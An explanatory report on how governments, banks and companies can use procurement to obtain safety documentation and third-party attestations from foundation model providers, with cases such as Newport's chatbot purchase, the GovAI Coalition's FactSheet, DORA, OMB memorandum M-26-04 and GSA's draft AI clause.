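# Using procurement to obtain safety documentation and third-party attestations from foundation model providers

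## The documents, the parties and the stages of a purchase

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most organisations that use one buy access to it, often as part of another company's product, and depend on the sellers for information about its abilities, failures and testing. During procurement, the process of choosing a supplier and agreeing terms, the buyer can ask for this information and for outside confirmation of it before paying.

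Ahead of a council meeting on December 11, 2024, the city manager of Newport, Rhode Island, recommended a contract of up to $14,000 for an AI system to answer residents' questions by phone and on the web. The local news site What's Up Newp reported that the contract would run for a six-month trial, with a full refund if the city cancelled in the first 30 days. The site spells the vendor's name "Polymorphic", but the products match those of Polimorphic, a New York company that sells search, chat and voice assistants to local governments.

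Ten days before the meeting, Polimorphic had posted its answers to a standard list of questions for AI vendors as its *GovAI Coalition Vendor Fact Sheet* (2024). The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Polimorphic did no training of its own. Customers received OpenAI's updates automatically and could not go back to an earlier version. Polimorphic reported 90% accuracy in internal testing. Asked whether anyone had studied the system's accuracy or bias, it replied that it had no formal studies to share but that customers had run their own tests. Among possible biases it named those "inherent in the pre-trained GPT-4o model". It listed content filters, regular audits of the answers and user feedback as remedies, but did not describe the model's biases.

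OpenAI knows how it trained GPT-4o and what its testers found before release. Polimorphic knows how its software looks up city documents, what instructions it gives the model and which questions it used for testing. Newport knows what its residents ask and what a wrong answer about a tax deadline would cost them. The city has to decide whether to buy the software, but it has the least direct access to information about the model.

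### Provider, intermediary, deployer

OpenAI is the *provider* here: the company that develops the foundation model and holds the first-hand information about it. Newport would be the *deployer*, the organisation that buys the model, or a product built on it, and puts it to use. Polimorphic is an *intermediary*, a term that also takes in cloud platforms, resellers and integrators. (Legal usage differs a little. Under the EU's AI Act a company that sells a finished chatbot under its own name can itself be a "provider", of the AI system, while the model's developer is the provider of the general-purpose model.)

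Supply chains can be longer. Montgomery County, Maryland, bought its chatbot from Zammo.ai, which built it on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, according to Technology Record's *Issue 37* (2025). A question from the county about the model has to pass through both Zammo.ai and Microsoft to reach OpenAI.

Questions about a foundation model often stop at the vendor that builds on it. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, interviewed vendors and public officials about the questionnaire that Polimorphic filled in. Vendors who build on models such as GPT-4 said they could not describe the training data or the model's internals because they had no access to that information. Some wanted the form to offer ready-made answers for the common foundation models, since "everyone is using GPT". In an article by Descant for *Government Technology*, a member of the coalition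 behind the questionnaire urged OpenAI to fill in the form itself.

### What the documents contain

Five kinds of document come up repeatedly, and a buyer can learn much more about the model from some than from others.

An *acceptable use policy* sets out what customers may not do with the model. In 2024, OpenAI's policy barred developers from offering tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. A city whose chatbot takes questions about evictions would need to know about this restriction. However, the policy lists the customer's duties and contains almost nothing about how the model behaves.

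A *model card* is the provider's summary of a model's training, intended uses, test results, risks and limits. Meta's card for Llama 3.1, also from 2024, listed eight supported languages and treated use in others as out of scope unless a developer did further work. Newport wanted a system that could reply in any language, so a limit like this could have changed its shortlist.

A *system card* is longer and covers a model as released, its safeguards, and the tests of both. OpenAI's card for GPT-4o described the risk that the model would imitate a real person's voice and the filter meant to prevent this. It also rated the model's potential for dangerous uses as "medium" for persuasion and "low" for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous action.

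Those ratings mean little without the *safety framework* they are based on, which is the provider's standing statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under the version of OpenAI's framework then in force, the company could release only models rated "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place.

An *evaluation report* gives the method and results of particular tests. For example, the non-profit METR ran GPT-4o as an agent on 77 multi-step tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and compared it with earlier models. A useful report states the model version, the tools the model had and how the testers scored it, because changing any of these can change the result.

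Providers use the titles loosely, and one company's model card may be as long as another's system card, so a buyer does better to list the information it needs than to request a document by title.

The model card's history explains some of its limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), a year after Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, which were modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. A model card was to be a brief document giving a model's intended use and its error rates for different groups of people. The paper's worked examples were a detector of smiles in photographs and a scorer of toxic comments. The maker of a smile detector can report how well it performs its one task, but a foundation model has thousands of uses, and its provider has probably never tested it on Newport's parking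 rules.

The questionnaire that Polimorphic answered is based on this work. It is the *FactSheet for AI Systems*, which the GovAI Coalition, formed by US state and local governments in 2023, wrote for public purchasing. The FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions, starting with the system's purpose and intended domain and then its training data. Kuehnert and colleagues count more than 300 public bodies that use it. The City of San José likens the completed form to the "nutrition facts" on a food packet, though it is less standardized because vendors answer in free text rather than fixed units. Buyers assess how much each vendor discloses when they compare bids.

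### Four kinds of assurance

All of these documents except some evaluation reports come from the seller. A buyer who wants more than the seller's own claims can ask for an *attestation*, a signed statement that stated criteria are met, or for an outside examination. The names are similar, so it helps to ask who is making the statement, what it covers, and which criteria it is based on.

| Kind of assurance | Who speaks | About what | Against which criteria |
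|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | The supplier | Whatever it signs for: the model, the product or the company | The buyer's list, or the supplier's own |
| Certification (a third-party attestation) | An independent certification body | An organisation or a product | A published standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI |
| Independent evaluation | Testers outside the provider | The model itself, in a stated version and set-up | A set of tests and a scoring method, often with no pass mark |
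| Safety audit | An outside auditor with non-public information | The provider's safety claims and practices | Whether the claims are true and the practices adequate |

Polimorphic's 90% figure falls short even of the first row because it is unsigned and was published without the number of questions or the rules for marking an answer correct. A city could ask an officer of the company to sign a statement confirming the figure, with the method attached. The officer could not usefully sign one about GPT-4o's training data, because Polimorphic has never seen it.

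Buyers most easily make mistakes about what an attestation covers. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often treat security reports and ISO certificates as a sign of sound practice, but no comparable certification exists for a model's behaviour or bias. A company can hold a valid certificate for how it manages AI even if its chatbot gives residents the wrong filing date.

A procurement form should also define "third-party" and related audit terms, because their meanings vary. In its *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asks its suppliers for copies of any red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and of any "first-party, second-party or third-party" audits, or an explanation of why they are unavailable. A first-party audit is the company's own. Standards bodies use "second-party" for an audit from the customer's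 side, while some writers on AI audits use it for one by a contractor whom the developer pays. A vendor could answer the same question truthfully in either sense.

More assurance costs more, so it makes little sense to demand a safety audit for a $14,000 trial. In a Biden-era paper, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded from US cybersecurity purchasing that the government should reserve compliance audits, which are expensive, for riskier systems. Outside auditors can make up for missing staff and skills, but the government should give final approval.

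### Why the purchase is the time to ask

Most AI tools that governments adopt come from outside vendors, as Johnson, Eslami and colleagues (2024) note in the first empirical study of how US cities' purchasing shapes their decisions about AI. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019), the classic work on the consequences, argues that these vendors end up making policy that nobody reviews. Machine-learning systems take over judgments that officials used to make, and whoever designs a system makes policy decisions about what it should aim at, which data it learns from and which errors it tolerates. Purchasing rules deal with price, competition and fairness between bidders. They don't require the public debate or reasoned record that a policy decision normally would.

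Mulligan and Bamberger's leading case is COMPAS, software that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing to estimate whether an offender would commit further crimes. A defendant challenged it up to the state's supreme court, but the courts could not establish how the software used gender. They found no sign that the state had considered the question when it bought the system. A city buying a chatbot faces smaller versions of the same problem. For example, someone has to decide how sure the chatbot should be before it answers a resident instead of passing the call to a clerk, and the vendor's default applies if the city never asks.

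They want agencies to drop the "procurement mindset" and apply administrative law, with expert deliberation and public participation. On that view, a completed FactSheet can at most inform the decision.

The case for putting documentation demands into the purchase rests on timing, because the buyer can still refuse until it signs. Refusing is harder afterwards, when staff have learned the system, residents expect it, and the vendor has the contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) calls procurement the "first line of defense" and notes that a contract clause needs no new law. The same paper shows that states make little use of this opportunity. In thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, 77% of provisions were boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency, and 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability.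 Some of those contracts run for a decade or more.

Refusing to buy works only on a seller to which the sale matters. If Newport turned Polimorphic down, Polimorphic would notice but OpenAI would not, and OpenAI would lose nothing if every rival bidder also ran on GPT. A buyer's *leverage* is its ability to make supplying a document worth more to the provider than withholding it, and it depends on figures that the buyer can roughly estimate.

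### The stages, and what the buyer can still withhold

A buyer can make its demand at six points, and has something different in hand at each.

The earliest stage is the *market inquiry*, when the buyer asks suppliers what exists before fixing its requirements. DC government's *AI Procurement Handbook* places this request for information before the formal solicitation. The buyer has little leverage at this stage because it can withhold only an invitation or a favourable specification. But the inquiry costs little, and the buyer learns which documents exist while it can still write the tender around them.

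In the *tender*, the formal call for bids, the buyer can refuse to admit a bidder to the competition or withhold points from its bid. The DC handbook places its AI FactSheet for third-party systems at this stage, next to the evaluation factors. Much of the buyer's leverage here comes from competition. When Cupertino, California, sought a citywide chatbot in November 2025, 22 companies, including Polimorphic, added themselves to its list of interested firms. The City of Cupertino's *Cupertino Citywide AI Chatbot Solutions and Services Details* (2025) included model evaluation and monitoring in the scope of work from the start, so bidders had to price them.

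At *award*, the buyer can still refuse to buy. In San José, the city's privacy office weighs the vendor's FactSheet and an impact assessment by city staff, then approves or rejects the system. A public buyer can usually enforce only what its tender asked for, since new conditions at this point would be unfair to the losing bidders. A private company has more freedom to add demands this late.

*Signature* is the last stage at which the buyer can withhold the whole purchase. Newport's draft resolution let the council chair sign only after a favourable review by the city's lawyer, and a missing document could have delayed signing at no cost to the city. After signing, the buyer can withhold only what the contract allows, such as payment, acceptance or the launch. Newport's 30-day refund right was one such term. Cupertino planned to have staff try the chatbot in a closed test environment before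 residents saw it. *Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension* (Quinlan, 2026) reported that Maricopa County, Arizona, ran 11,000 prompts through its assistant, built on IBM models, before the launch in June 2026. Such tests can show how the assembled product answers local questions, but not how the provider trained the underlying model.

A *change of model* is the stage buyers most easily overlook, and it can make every document out of date at once. A contract can let the buyer refuse a new version until it receives updated documents. Under the terms Polimorphic described in 2024, updates were automatic and could not be reversed, so a city could only accept the change or stop using the product.

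At *renewal*, the buyer can again refuse to buy, though the cost of switching makes refusal harder. The Federation of American Scientists would make an AI fact sheet a condition of renewal as well as of award. The buyer also needs some evidence of its own by then, which many cities may not have. Their oversight of chatbots "remains focused on basic operational metrics", according to Bill Maurer, whose team at UC Irvine (2026) is developing better tests. A city can therefore reach the renewal date knowing its system's uptime but not how often its answers were correct.

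Governments acquire a lot of AI without going through these stages in order. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* raises the problem of proposals that bypass the usual solicitation. Vendors also add AI features to software that a government already has under contract, and many local governments adopt terms that another state negotiated instead of running their own competition. These buyers may not have a real chance to ask for safety documentation and attestations until the contract comes up for renewal.

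## Estimating how much leverage a buyer has

A provider that receives a request for a document has to weigh what it might lose by refusing against what it would spend by complying. Roughly, it supplies the document when

*(number of buyers asking) × (margin at stake per buyer) × (chance that each walks away) > cost of producing the document + expected legal and competitive cost of disclosing it*

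The margin is the buyer's payments minus the cost of serving that buyer. The chance of walking away is only the increase caused by a refusal, so a customer who would leave or stay regardless adds nothing. The expected cost of disclosure is the possible loss times its likelihood, so a 1% chance of a $10 million lawsuit counts as $100,000.

Providers do not publish these figures. The numbers below are illustrative, and a buyer should substitute its own.

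Suppose a company spends $2 million a year on a model, the provider keeps half of that as margin, and there is a 5% chance that the company will leave if it doesn't get the document. The provider's expected loss from refusing is then $50,000 a year in margin. With twenty such companies, it is $1 million. Sharing an existing report under a confidentiality agreement might cost the provider $5,000, mostly in lawyers' time, while commissioning a new outside evaluation might cost $400,000.

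A small city has much less leverage. Newport's chatbot contract was worth up to $14,000. If a tenth of that went to OpenAI, it would make $700 in profit at the same 50% margin. Even a one-in-two chance of losing the city's business would then be an expected loss of only $350.

| Who asks | At stake for the provider | Share an existing report ($5,000) | Commission an evaluation ($400,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
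| One small city, through a vendor | $350 | No | No |
| One company spending $2 million | $50,000 | Yes | No |
| Eight such companies | $400,000 | Yes | Break-even |
| Twenty such companies | $1 million | Yes | Yes, if disclosure costs stay under $600,000 |

A single company would have to spend more than $16 million a year to justify the evaluation by itself.

A provider pays for an evaluation once, however many customers read it, but it may have to negotiate a separate confidentiality agreement with each customer. Fifteen companies like Newport would put $5,250 at stake, enough for one agreement covering the whole group but far too little for fifteen separate ones. Evaluations also go out of date. A provider that releases four major versions a year and has each one evaluated pays $1.6 million, so twenty companies would no longer be enough. They might do better to ask for one full evaluation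 a year and a short summary of what changed in between.

### What one buyer can get, what takes a group, what takes a law

A single buyer of moderate size can usually expect to get documents that already exist and would do little harm if they leaked. Examples include a security audit report, a summary of tests the provider has already run, and a written answer to a specific question about the model. Confidentiality helps with such requests because it reduces the expected harm from disclosure, but it barely changes the work needed to produce a document.

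Buyers generally need to act as a group to get new work from a provider, such as an outside evaluation for a particular use (benefits advice in Spanish, for example) or a report in a format the provider doesn't already use. A very large customer can do this alone.

Disclosing some documents would cost the provider more than any realistic group of buyers could offset. A full account of the training data might expose the provider to copyright claims and show competitors how it built the model. If the expected cost were $50 million, a thousand of the $2 million customers would have to ask together. A law can compel disclosure where buyers can't, because it adds a penalty for withholding. It can also reduce the competitive disadvantage, since rivals have to disclose the same thing.

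The condition has two weaknesses. First, it counts only one reason for disclosure, which is to keep the buyers who ask. Providers also publish some documents to comply with the law, attract new customers or score well in transparency rankings, so the condition is a guide only to requests for unpublished material. Second, it assumes that someone at the provider does the calculation. Often an account manager will just decide whether the request is worth a call to the legal department, so some small buyers will get more than the condition predicts and some large buyers will get less.

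### What moves each figure

**Spend.** The relevant margin covers the whole period for which the provider could lose the customer. On the same assumptions, a three-year contract at $2 million a year puts $150,000 at stake, three times the one-year figure. Large organisations often waste this advantage because several departments buy the same model separately and only one asks for safety documentation or attestations.

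Threatening to leave gives a buyer little leverage if it has no other provider to switch to. The threat is more credible if the buyer has already run its own test questions through another provider's model and found the answers acceptable.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them, are a useful fallback because a buyer with its own copy doesn't depend on the developer for access. The buyer still has to pay for hardware and staff, or for a host, and its security rules may exclude some developers. The developer of an open-weight model may also earn nothing from the buyer's use of it, so the buyer has no payment to withhold and must rely on the published documents and its own tests. Open weights therefore give a buyer leverage mainly by letting it threaten to leave a provider that charges for access.

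A buyer has less leverage when switching models is expensive. If moving to another model would take $100,000 of engineers' time and the missing document is worth $60,000 to the buyer, the buyer will stay, and the provider can probably guess this. Buyers can lower the cost of moving by keeping their instructions and test questions in a form that works with any model. They can also commit in advance by publishing a rule that no contract goes ahead without the document, so that a manager who would rather not switch can't choose to stay without it.

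A buyer has more leverage as renewal approaches. Its chance of leaving might rise from 5% in the middle of a contract to 20% in the months before renewal, which would raise the amount at stake from $50,000 to $200,000. A buyer that wants a new evaluation should ask well before the renewal date, because evaluations take time to arrange. Timing is harder for a group of buyers because their contracts end at different times. If twenty buyers renew evenly through the year, only five are deciding in any quarter. The group can partly fix this by announcing one date after which all its members will require the document.

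**Buying direct or through an intermediary.** Suppose the $2 million goes to a software vendor, which passes $200,000 of it to the provider. The buyer then puts only $5,000 at stake for the provider, a tenth of what it would if it bought direct. The vendor has far more to lose if the buyer leaves. If the vendor spends $20 million a year with the provider across all its customers, it puts $500,000 at stake at the same 5%, enough to cover the cost of an evaluation. So the buyer should press the vendor to make the request to the provider. This works best with vendors that can send their traffic to several providers' models. A vendor that has built everything on one model may find it as hard to switch as its customers do.

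### Free-riding

An outside evaluation of a model is useful to all of the model's customers, including those who didn't ask for it, so each has a reason to let another customer ask.

Suppose twenty companies each put $50,000 at stake and value the evaluation at $30,000. Together they value it at $600,000, well above its $400,000 cost. Asking costs each company $10,000 in staff time, legal fees and delay. If disclosure costs the provider nothing, it agrees to the evaluation once nine companies ask. A company therefore gains from asking only if exactly eight others ask, which it can't know in advance. If more do, it could have stayed silent, saved $10,000 and still got the evaluation. If fewer do, it wastes the $10,000. All twenty can therefore stay silent for years, although each would be $20,000 better off if they all asked.

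One remedy is a conditional pledge, in which each company promises to ask if at least eight others promise the same. A shared questionnaire also helps by making it easier to ask. Or the provider can give the evaluation only to customers who requested it and signed a confidentiality agreement. Companies then can't get the evaluation without asking, but the findings are also kept from the public and outside researchers. Sometimes one customer is so large that it asks for its own reasons, and everyone else benefits.

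Private companies need legal advice before they agree to refuse a supplier together, because competition law can treat this as an illegal boycott. Agreeing on a list of questions carries much less risk.

### The GovAI Coalition as a buyers' group

The GovAI Coalition grew out of San José's unsuccessful attempt in 2023 to get information from companies about privacy and data use in their products. Vendors "were hesitant to provide the information", according to the coalition's *Government AI Coalition*, and staff in other governments had met the same reluctance. About 50 agencies attended the first meeting that November, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) put membership above 150 by the following March, when the coalition published its FactSheet and standard contract clauses. By August 2025 the coalition counted more than 850 agencies, though Kuehnert and colleagues give a figure of just over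 600.

The coalition's membership is a poor estimate of how many buyers ask for the FactSheet, because a member can make it a condition of bidding, request it in an early conversation or never mention it. Kuehnert and colleagues counted 39 completed FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025. The members' spending matters too. If all 850 agencies asked, and each put as much money at stake for the model's provider as Newport, the total would be $297,500, still less than the $400,000 cost of an evaluation. Big members such as San Antonio and San Diego would raise that total considerably, but only if they were prepared to refuse to buy.

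The coalition's clearest achievement is to make requests less work for both sides, since an agency doesn't have to write its own questions and a vendor can reuse its answers. Under the registry plan the City of San José presented, vendors would file company details and FactSheets online, and agencies would report which products they had used and review them. Those reviews could be more useful than the forms, which vendors fill in themselves. The standard clauses were meant to give members "more teeth on AI-specific issues" than their existing privacy and security terms. The Federation of American Scientists wants state governments to adopt standard clauses too, in line with the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute.

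The coalition also has leverage because it controls access that vendors want. Kuehnert and colleagues report that, in practice, a vendor has to submit a FactSheet before it can join the coalition or sell to member agencies. But the FactSheet takes little work to produce. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that the form is complete, so a vendor can satisfy them without any new testing.

Public purchasing law limits how much more the members can do together. According to notes published by the City of San José, Portland's procurement staff advised that vetting AI vendors can be illegal in Oregon because of the state's rules on transparency and fairness to vendors. The GovAI Coalition keeps companies out of activities that may involve procurement so that they don't risk being disqualified from later bids.

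Cooperative purchasing, in which agencies adopt terms that another government negotiated, comes closer to a joint purchase. Members had submitted more than 100 such contracts by August 2025. Later buyers benefit from a requirement for an evaluation report only if the lead government included one.

San José is turning the coalition into a nonprofit with a $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation, ArcaMax reported. Its board members would serve as individuals instead of representing their cities. The members badly need people to read and check the FactSheets, and a nonprofit could raise money for that. But a board of individuals can't promise that any city will refuse to buy.

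### OneGov and the one-dollar price

A framework agreement concentrates buying power further, because a central body negotiates terms once and many agencies order under them. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US federal government's central purchasing agency, launched its version, OneGov, in April 2025. That August, OpenAI agreed to offer ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic also offered Claude for $1, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency.

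At these prices, the provider probably loses money on every agency that uses the product heavily, so such an agency gains no leverage by threatening to cancel this year's order.

But the providers presumably offer the discount in the hope of a full-price contract later, and the buyer can put that contract at risk. For example, an agency with 10,000 staff might later pay $300 per person a year. At a 50% margin, that contract would earn the provider $1.5 million a year. If the provider sees a 40% chance of getting it, the expected profit is $600,000 a year, and a 5% risk of losing the agency reduces that by $30,000. When the discount ends and the agency has to decide whether to pay full price, a 20% risk of refusal would put $300,000 a year at stake.

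An agency will find it much harder to refuse a provider's contract after a year of use. If it accepts a cheap first year and leaves its documentation demands for the renewal, it has probably given away much of its leverage.

But when several providers charge almost nothing, an agency can run two or three models side by side, which makes it easier to switch. GSA also has an advantage over any single agency because it negotiates for all of them. It has no reason to wait for another agency to ask, and a provider that refuses its requests risks losing access to a very large market.

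On balance, deep discounts weaken the individual agency's bargaining position and leave most of the leverage with GSA, both when it signs the agreement and when the price resets. GSA can use that leverage to seek documents as well as lower prices, and some federal rules already call for those documents. But negotiators can press only a limited number of demands, and they may put price first because a one-dollar price is better publicity than an evaluation report.

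### "Our regulator requires it"

Banks and insurers can sometimes raise the chance of walking away close to 100%, because the law forbids them to sign without certain terms.

The strongest example is the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms' use of information and communication technology since January 2025. When a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" (as reproduced in Advisera's *Article 30*). If an audit would affect other customers' rights, the two sides can agree on another form of assurance. A bank that spends $2 million a year and cannot lawfully buy without these rights puts nearly the whole $1 million margin at stake, as much as twenty ordinary companies would.

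DORA's detailed rules, which appear in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, also let firms share the work through pooled audits and pooled testing where appropriate. Ten banks could split a $400,000 examination at $40,000 each. But EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, says that each firm's management remains responsible for the audit arrangements, and that each firm must keep the right to request changes to its audit clauses even when it joins a pooled audit. These duties reduce free-riding, because a bank that stays out of the pool still needs its own evidence.

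DORA also gives regulators powers beyond the contract over technology suppliers they designate as critical to the financial sector. A European supervisor, the Lead Overseer, can request documents, security audit reports and incident reports from these suppliers. A supplier can decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must not be misleading. If it refuses to comply with a formal decision, it faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a supplier with $10 billion in annual turnover, that is up to about $274,000 a day and $50 million in total. National regulators can also require financial firms to end their contracts with a supplier that opposes an inspection.

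Three things limit how much this helps a bank that wants safety documentation for a foundation model:

- The overseer receives the documents, and the bank may never see them.
- The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. An inspection outside the EU also needs the supplier's consent.
- DORA deals with whether a service is secure, stays available and recovers from failure. A bank can rely on it when it asks for a security audit. It has a much weaker case when it asks how often the model gives customers wrong advice.

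US banks have less to cite. For fifteen years they could cite federal guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from decisions based on faulty models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it on April 17 of that year, and the two other main federal bank regulators issued the same text. The new guidance has a section on vendors that looks helpful at first. Under it, sound practice includes understanding a vendor model's "conceptual soundness, design, development data, and performance", even though the vendor may keep its code and data private.

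However, a footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to decide on the right controls under their general risk management. The guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable, so a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for ignoring it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists streamlined expectations for validating vendor models among the main changes. A bank can still cite SR 26-2 when it buys a conventional credit-scoring model, but if it cites the guidance to OpenAI or Anthropic, their lawyers could reply that it excludes generative AI.

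Other US guidance partly fills the gap. According to Tyche Consulting, joint guidance from June 2023 on managing outside suppliers still governs models that a bank uses through a vendor. The OCC, which regulates national banks, announced an upcoming request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that by June, regulators were already questioning banks in writing and in conversation, without prescribing anything.

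In November, the OCC (2026) published a framework for bank examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Its sixteen components include vendor risk, testing and documentation. The framework sets no requirements, but Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) advises banks that it indicates what examiners may consider, including vendor management. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the umbrella group for state examiners has published the questions they may ask and the documents they may use, and state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

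However, Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that new federal standards for supervisory warnings and enforcement direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from "process and documentation concerns". Examiners could easily classify a missing model card as a documentation concern.

A US bank should avoid telling a provider that its regulator requires a safety report on a generative model. It can truthfully write that examiners may ask how it vetted the model and that it needs evidence to show them. That probably makes the bank somewhat more likely to walk away, though far less so than DORA's mandatory terms do. The American Bankers Association has asked the OCC to support shared standards for checking suppliers, the ABA Banking Journal reported, and wants regulators to examine more suppliers directly.

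## What the US federal government asked for and obtained

The US federal government probably has more leverage over foundation model providers than any other buyer, because the General Services Administration (GSA) can negotiate for all federal agencies at once. It used that leverage between December 2025 and October 2026. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, first told agencies which documents to request when they buy a language model. GSA then wrote a contract clause on how sellers must handle government data, model changes and government testing.

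### The documents agencies must request

OMB had already issued general rules for buying AI in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-22. The rules bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent, and Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) links the similar ban in GSA's clause to them. M-25-22 doesn't cover some products. Jenner & Block, another law firm, describes a two-part test based on whether a product is widely available to the public and whether its AI is part of a product with substantial other uses. An ordinary word processor with a writing assistant would probably be exempt.

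The second memorandum, M-26-04, deals with large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) covers nearly every LLM that an agency buys, and agencies must also ask about LLMs inside other software. In each solicitation they must request four things:

1. The acceptable use policy, which the model's developer usually writes.
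2. Model, system or data cards.
3. Resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides.
4. A way for users to report outputs that violate the memorandum's principles. A general inbox is enough.

OMB sets no minimum content for the cards and notes that vendors rarely produce all three kinds of card. It says the cards often summarise the training process, known risks and benchmark scores. The largest providers already give ordinary customers most of what is on this list, so even a buyer with little leverage could expect to get it. The request probably achieves more with intermediaries, since a reseller that wants federal work now has a reason to obtain the provider's card and pass it on.

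An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it, and OMB suggests that systems facing the public might. The longer list has four parts:

- **Training and set-up.** This includes steps that affect factual accuracy, the standing instructions given to the model, the outputs that its filters block, any training done abroad, and any changes made to comply with foreign rules.
- **Test results.** Agencies can request the vendor's bias tests, with the method, and its benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty and accuracy.
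- **Controls for the customer.** Examples are tools for adding instructions, comparing models and seeing which sources an answer came from.
- **Changes by an intermediary.** A vendor that did not develop the model can be asked what filters, instructions or further training it added.

The last part would be especially useful to a buyer of a product like Polimorphic's, because OpenAI's system card can't describe instructions that Polimorphic wrote.

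OMB advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. Agencies lose little by this, because few of them could learn much from the weights directly and they can test a model without having its weights.

OMB makes a bigger concession for agencies that buy through resellers. It admits that the information these agencies can get depends on "the willingness of the actual AI developer" to cooperate. OMB asks agencies to consider these "nuances" when they apply the rules, but it does not tell them to buy only from resellers that have secured the developer's cooperation. An agency can therefore accept little information from a reseller and still follow the memorandum.

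OMB also tells agencies to make the relevant documentation requirements *material* to eligibility and payment. A requirement is material if it is important enough that a breach can justify withholding payment or ending the contract. OMB has in mind a vendor that refuses to correct a problem after the agency identifies it, so a late model card would probably not be enough to end a contract. Making the requirements material also adds legal risk for a vendor that lies, because courts consider whether a false statement was material to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages for fraud.

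The rules apply to solicitations issued after December 11, 2025. Agencies should add the requirements to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend. This makes good use of a buyer's leverage at renewal. But the memorandum expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Many contracts will outlast it, so a vendor that dislikes the requirements may be able to avoid them by waiting for the memorandum to expire.

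### Safety information outside M-26-04

M-26-04 carries out President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles": LLMs should answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty, and they should be neutral and nonpartisan. Agencies collect the documents to check whether LLMs follow these principles, and OMB wants any extra requests to be directly relevant to the principles.

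Most of what safety researchers test for is therefore missing from the lists. OMB does not tell agencies to ask whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, how easily users can get around its safeguards, or whether it takes unauthorised actions when it works as an agent. It also does not mention the provider's safety framework or incident record. Red-teaming is on the longer list, but only as protection against biased output. A system card may well cover these subjects, but if it does not, M-26-04 gives the agency little basis for complaint.

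The memorandum requires no independent verification. The bias tests are "conducted by the vendor", and the benchmark scores also come from the vendor's evaluations. OMB does not ask for a certificate, an outside test or a signed statement that the results are accurate. An agency could use the evaluation tools on the longer list to compare models itself, if the vendor offers the tools and the agency has staff who can use them.

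A footnote in M-26-04 also allows agencies to use the disclosures "more broadly in the evaluation of offers" if the solicitation includes relevant evaluation factors. For example, an agency concerned about misuse could announce that it will award points for published tests of dangerous capabilities, then score each bidder's system card on them. The memo does not require agencies to do this.

The government can also get safety information outside procurement. In August 2026, White House officials said the government would review closed models, whose weights are not public, for security risks (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Such reviews may be a reason to keep questions about these risks out of ordinary tenders, but they don't help an agency choosing a chatbot for benefit claims unless someone shares the findings with it.

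### Three versions of GSA's clause

GSA published the first draft of its clause, numbered 552.239-7001, on March 6, 2026. It planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts from which agencies order commercial products on terms GSA has already negotiated. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) noted that the government had recently had a public dispute with Anthropic. GSA gave companies two weeks to comment and later extended the deadline to April 3.

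Under GSA's draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), GSA's terms would override any conflicting terms of the contractor or the provider. The contractor would be responsible for the provider's compliance, even though the provider had not signed the contract. Only American AI would be allowed, including its components. The government could use the system for any lawful purpose, and the system could not refuse a task because of the contractor's or provider's discretionary policies. The draft would have let agencies disregard much of what was in the acceptable use policies that OMB was telling them to collect.

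The draft also made the broadest request for safety documentation in the whole process. A contractor would have had to supply, on request and in confidence, system cards or their equivalent, methods for detecting bias, known limitations, performance figures, and any other information the government needed to evaluate the system's "performance, risks, and effectiveness". However, GSA asked only for "existing commercial documentation or disclosures", so a contractor that had not tested how its chatbot handles disability claims would not have had to do so.

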